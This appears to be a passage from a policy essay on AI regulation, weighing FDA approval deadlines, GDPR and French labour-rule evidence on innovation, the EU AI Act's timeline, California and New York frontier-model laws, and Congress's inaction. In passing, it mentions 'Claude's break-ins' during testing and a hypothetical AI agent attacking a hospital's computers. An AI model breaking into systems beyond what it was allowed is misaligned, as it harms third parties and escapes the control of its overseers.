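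A single drug could reverse that result. Philipson and colleagues measured harm from voluntary reports to the FDA by patients, doctors and companies, which miss most cases. In 2005 David Graham and colleagues used medical records to study Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004. They estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, 44 per cent of them fatal. Even the lower figure means almost 39,000 deaths. At 16 years lost per death, that is more than 600,000 years of life, twice the highest estimate of the benefit. An FDA official objected that these deaths came from a model full of assumptions, and the agency might have approved Vioxx without any deadline. Still, one mistake about a widely used product can cancel out the benefit of years of good decisions.

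### What is different about AI

A drug's molecule doesn't change after approval, but a company can retrain an AI model, give it new tools or connect it to more systems. A long review of the first version may therefore be a poor guide to the one people use a month later. This makes monitoring after release more important for AI than for drugs. Correcting a hasty decision can also be easier for AI, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, although nobody can recall every copy of a model that people have already downloaded.

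Patients who take a drug bear most of its risk and can decide with their doctors whether to accept it. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept a high chance that a drug will fail. But if an AI agent attacks a hospital's computers, the hospital did not agree to that risk and may not use AI at all. So users' willingness to take a risk is a much weaker reason to approve a dangerous model than to approve a dangerous drug.

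Harm from AI may also be harder to measure. Graham could compare patients who took Vioxx with similar patients who took other painkillers. If a model contributes to a cyberattack that disrupts a whole country, researchers have no similar unaffected group to use as a comparison.

The drug studies are most relevant to the deadlines in proposals for testing frontier models. The verifier in the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have about a week to judge a company's proposed fixes. If its income depended on answering in time, it would have the same incentive as the FDA to decide by the deadline and settle doubts later. A legislature could reduce the risk of rushed decisions by paying for more evaluators and allowing an extension when a test is incomplete. It would also have to decide what happens to the model in the meantime, because under the bill a model could already be on sale, whereas a drug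 stays off the market until it is approved.

### Measured effects on innovation

Advocates of speed worry less about bad approvals than about products that nobody builds. The best-known recent estimate of this loss concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies can do with personal data and requires them to protect it. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019.

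More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the EU's data protection law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 per cent. Developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will do well, so the losses included some that would have succeeded. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* puts the fall in successful new apps at more than 40 per cent. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the value users get from apps would eventually be 32 per cent lower than without the law.

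Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding apps that the GDPR did not affect, because it protects people in the EU wherever a developer is based. They therefore mainly compared the app store before and after the law. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control condition and probably overestimated how many apps left because of the GDPR. If Google had removed neglected apps at the same time, for instance, the data would look much the same.

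A survey of 650 German developers gives some direct evidence that the law had an effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey covered only developers who stayed in business, so it may understate the effect. It also cannot confirm that the law removed a third of all apps.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, makes a better comparison, between French companies on either side of a 50-employee threshold. When a company reaches 50 employees, it must create a works council, set up a health and safety committee and meet several other requirements. A company with 49 employees is otherwise much like one with 50, but has a strong reason not to grow.

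The researchers found that the share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Because this could have other causes, they also examined how companies responded when foreign demand for their products rose. Such a rise normally leads a company to innovate more, but companies just below the threshold responded much less, as one would expect if they were avoiding growth.

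Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns to estimate the effect on the whole economy. They estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 per cent on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7 per cent, which would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. However, the harm was confined to incremental patents, which cover small improvements on existing technology. A company that will pass the threshold anyway has a reason to attempt something large enough to justify the cost.

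This result is relevant to AI laws with thresholds, because a developer just below a limit on revenue or computing power might deliberately stay there. But companies spending billions of dollars on the frontier are well past most such limits. If the French pattern held for them, regulation would discourage minor products more than major advances. That would reassure people who fear losing the benefits of AI, but disappoint those who hoped ordinary regulation would slow the frontier.

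One study covers mobile apps, often from small developers, and the other covers labour law, so neither measures frontier AI. Both also leave out the benefits of the rules. Apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, although they were already moving in that direction, and the 32 per cent loss does not include the value of privacy. The French estimate does not include what workers gain from safer workplaces or a say in how their employer runs.

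Suppose AI produces benefits worth $1 trillion a year and a safety law reduces them by 5.7 per cent, or $57 billion. If the law is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $5 trillion, it is worth having as long as it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than about 1.1 percentage points. A study of innovation can help estimate the $57 billion, but the change in risk needs a separate estimate.

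### Five years of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of slow rule-making for AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, consultation and drafting | February 2020 – April 2021 | 14 |
| Political negotiation | April 2021 – December 2023 | 32 |
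| Final text, votes and publication | December 2023 – August 2024 | 8 |
| Preparation for the general-purpose rules | August 2024 – August 2025 | 12 |
| General-purpose rules apply, but the Commission can't yet enforce them | August 2025 – August 2026 | 12 |

Public participation explains little of the delay. More than 1,200 people and organisations responded to the white paper, and the whole consultation stage, including writing the proposal, took 14 months. Taiwan's deliberative poll took only weeks to organise, although it dealt with a much narrower question.

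Political negotiation took longest, partly because the technology changed. The 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use. It banned a few practices, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and left most other uses alone. Models that could be used for almost anything did not fit this scheme, and the proposal had no separate rules for them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament added duties for developers of such models.

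Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models because they feared for Europe's competitiveness. The final law still requires developers to document these models. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

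Slowness had one accidental benefit. If the EU had passed the original text within 18 months, its new AI law would have arrived in October 2022, just before ChatGPT, with almost nothing about the models that now cause most concern, and the EU would have had to start negotiating again. But the EU took more than four years to get from a proposal to an enforceable rule, and Amodei notes that in only four years AI went from struggling with a single line of code to producing most of the leading AI companies' software.

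The law's remaining details also took time. Independent experts, with contributions from about a thousand participants, wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models. They were due to finish in May 2025 but published it that July, about three weeks before the duties began. The code is voluntary, and most major developers have agreed to follow it, but Chatham House considers it vulnerable to political pressure.

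The rules on high-risk uses fared worse. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules, and the EU agreed in 2026. The start date for duties on uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved to August 2028.

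Unlike the FDA, which hurried to meet its deadline, the EU postponed its own. The delay avoids enforcing rules before anyone knows how to follow them, but people refused a job or a loan by a faulty system must wait another 16 months for the protection their representatives voted for. It also gives companies a reason to put off preparing. Judging by public interest in the GDPR, people leave much to the end. Google searches, questions from developers and edits to the Wikipedia article all peaked in the quarter when the law took effect, two years after the EU passed it.

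The deferral leaves the rules for general-purpose models in place. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

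On safety, the EU has some of the strongest powers over frontier models, but it got them late and they have gaps. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market, so it may not cover incidents like Claude's break-ins, which happened during testing. The EU also set aside only about €1 billion for enforcement and implementation, and a regulator that can't hire enough experts will have to rely on what companies tell it.

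The rules probably slow development only slightly at the frontier, because developers don't need the Commission's approval before each release. They may do more to slow small companies that sell high-risk systems, and uncertainty about dates has added to the slowdown.

The Act does best on legitimacy. Elected governments and an elected parliament negotiated it in a process the public could follow, and a court can review the Commission's actions. But the process was not equally open to everyone. Digital companies increased their spending on lobbying in Brussels by more than 50 per cent in four years, to $175 million in 2025. The law's results do not yet show that it can prevent serious harm.

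### What the states gave up to pass a law

American states acted faster by requiring less of developers. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have exposed developers to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the question, and their June 2025 report helped shape a narrower bill, SB 53.

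New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that same month. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 2025 | March 2025 |
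| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
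| Given up | The audits, shutdown duty and liability of SB 1047 | The ban on unreasonably risky releases, and fines of up to $30 million |

Each bill took about nine months from introduction to signature. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047, California's process took almost 20 months, still less than the EU spent on negotiation alone.

Illinois followed in early 2026 with SB 315, which Anthropic also supported. Amodei groups it with the other two as transparency legislation, which is meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. He expected the disclosures to help legislators write more precise laws later. When he called for mandatory testing in June 2026, he worried that policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

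The state laws do more than collect information. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes some of the industry's voluntary promises enforceable. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for developers to break promises quietly, but it does not require them to make adequate ones.

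The fines are also small. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent of that revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit may deter such a company more than the fine.

California's and New York's laws hardly slow development, since a developer that has published a framework and completed a report can release its model without waiting for permission. Their effect on safety is also modest. Early reports of accidents might help other companies avoid the same mistake, but neither law would let an official stop a dangerous release in advance.

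These state laws have more legitimacy than a private agreement, because elected legislators passed them in public and anyone can read them. But a few states are setting terms for companies whose models affect the whole world. People elsewhere can read the disclosures but had no say in what companies must disclose. The final bargaining was also less open than the legislative votes. In New York, the governor and a few negotiators removed the most important restriction after both chambers had approved it.

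### What Congress left undone

Congress has not passed a law requiring safety reviews of frontier models. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. Neither that bill nor the Sanders–Casar bill has passed, and the FRONTIER Act is still before a House committee.

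Some members of Congress also tried to stop the states from acting. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with his policy. A company could therefore face several sets of state rules without knowing which would stay in force, while the public had no national standard to rely on.

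Congress's inaction has had the benefits of keeping the legal cost of developing AI low and keeping a mistaken technical rule out of federal law. Amodei said that detailed rules written in 2023 might have missed the important dangers, and Congress avoided that risk. But it also passed up measures that needed much less foresight, such as a national requirement to report accidents. Three years of these reports would have given Congress better evidence for the decisions it now faces.

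On safety, the federal government still depends heavily on companies' promises, including those in the White House Accord. A future president can discard an executive policy as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's reporting order. Companies that expect a policy to disappear have less reason to invest in complying with it.

The damage to legitimacy is easier to see, because the government has acted quickly even though legislation has been slow. The Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's most capable models overnight in June 2026, and officials and companies agreed on a confidential framework two months later. Congress could have decided in advance who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long. The department could then have acted just as fast in June, and the people who lost access would have had a published rule to challenge.
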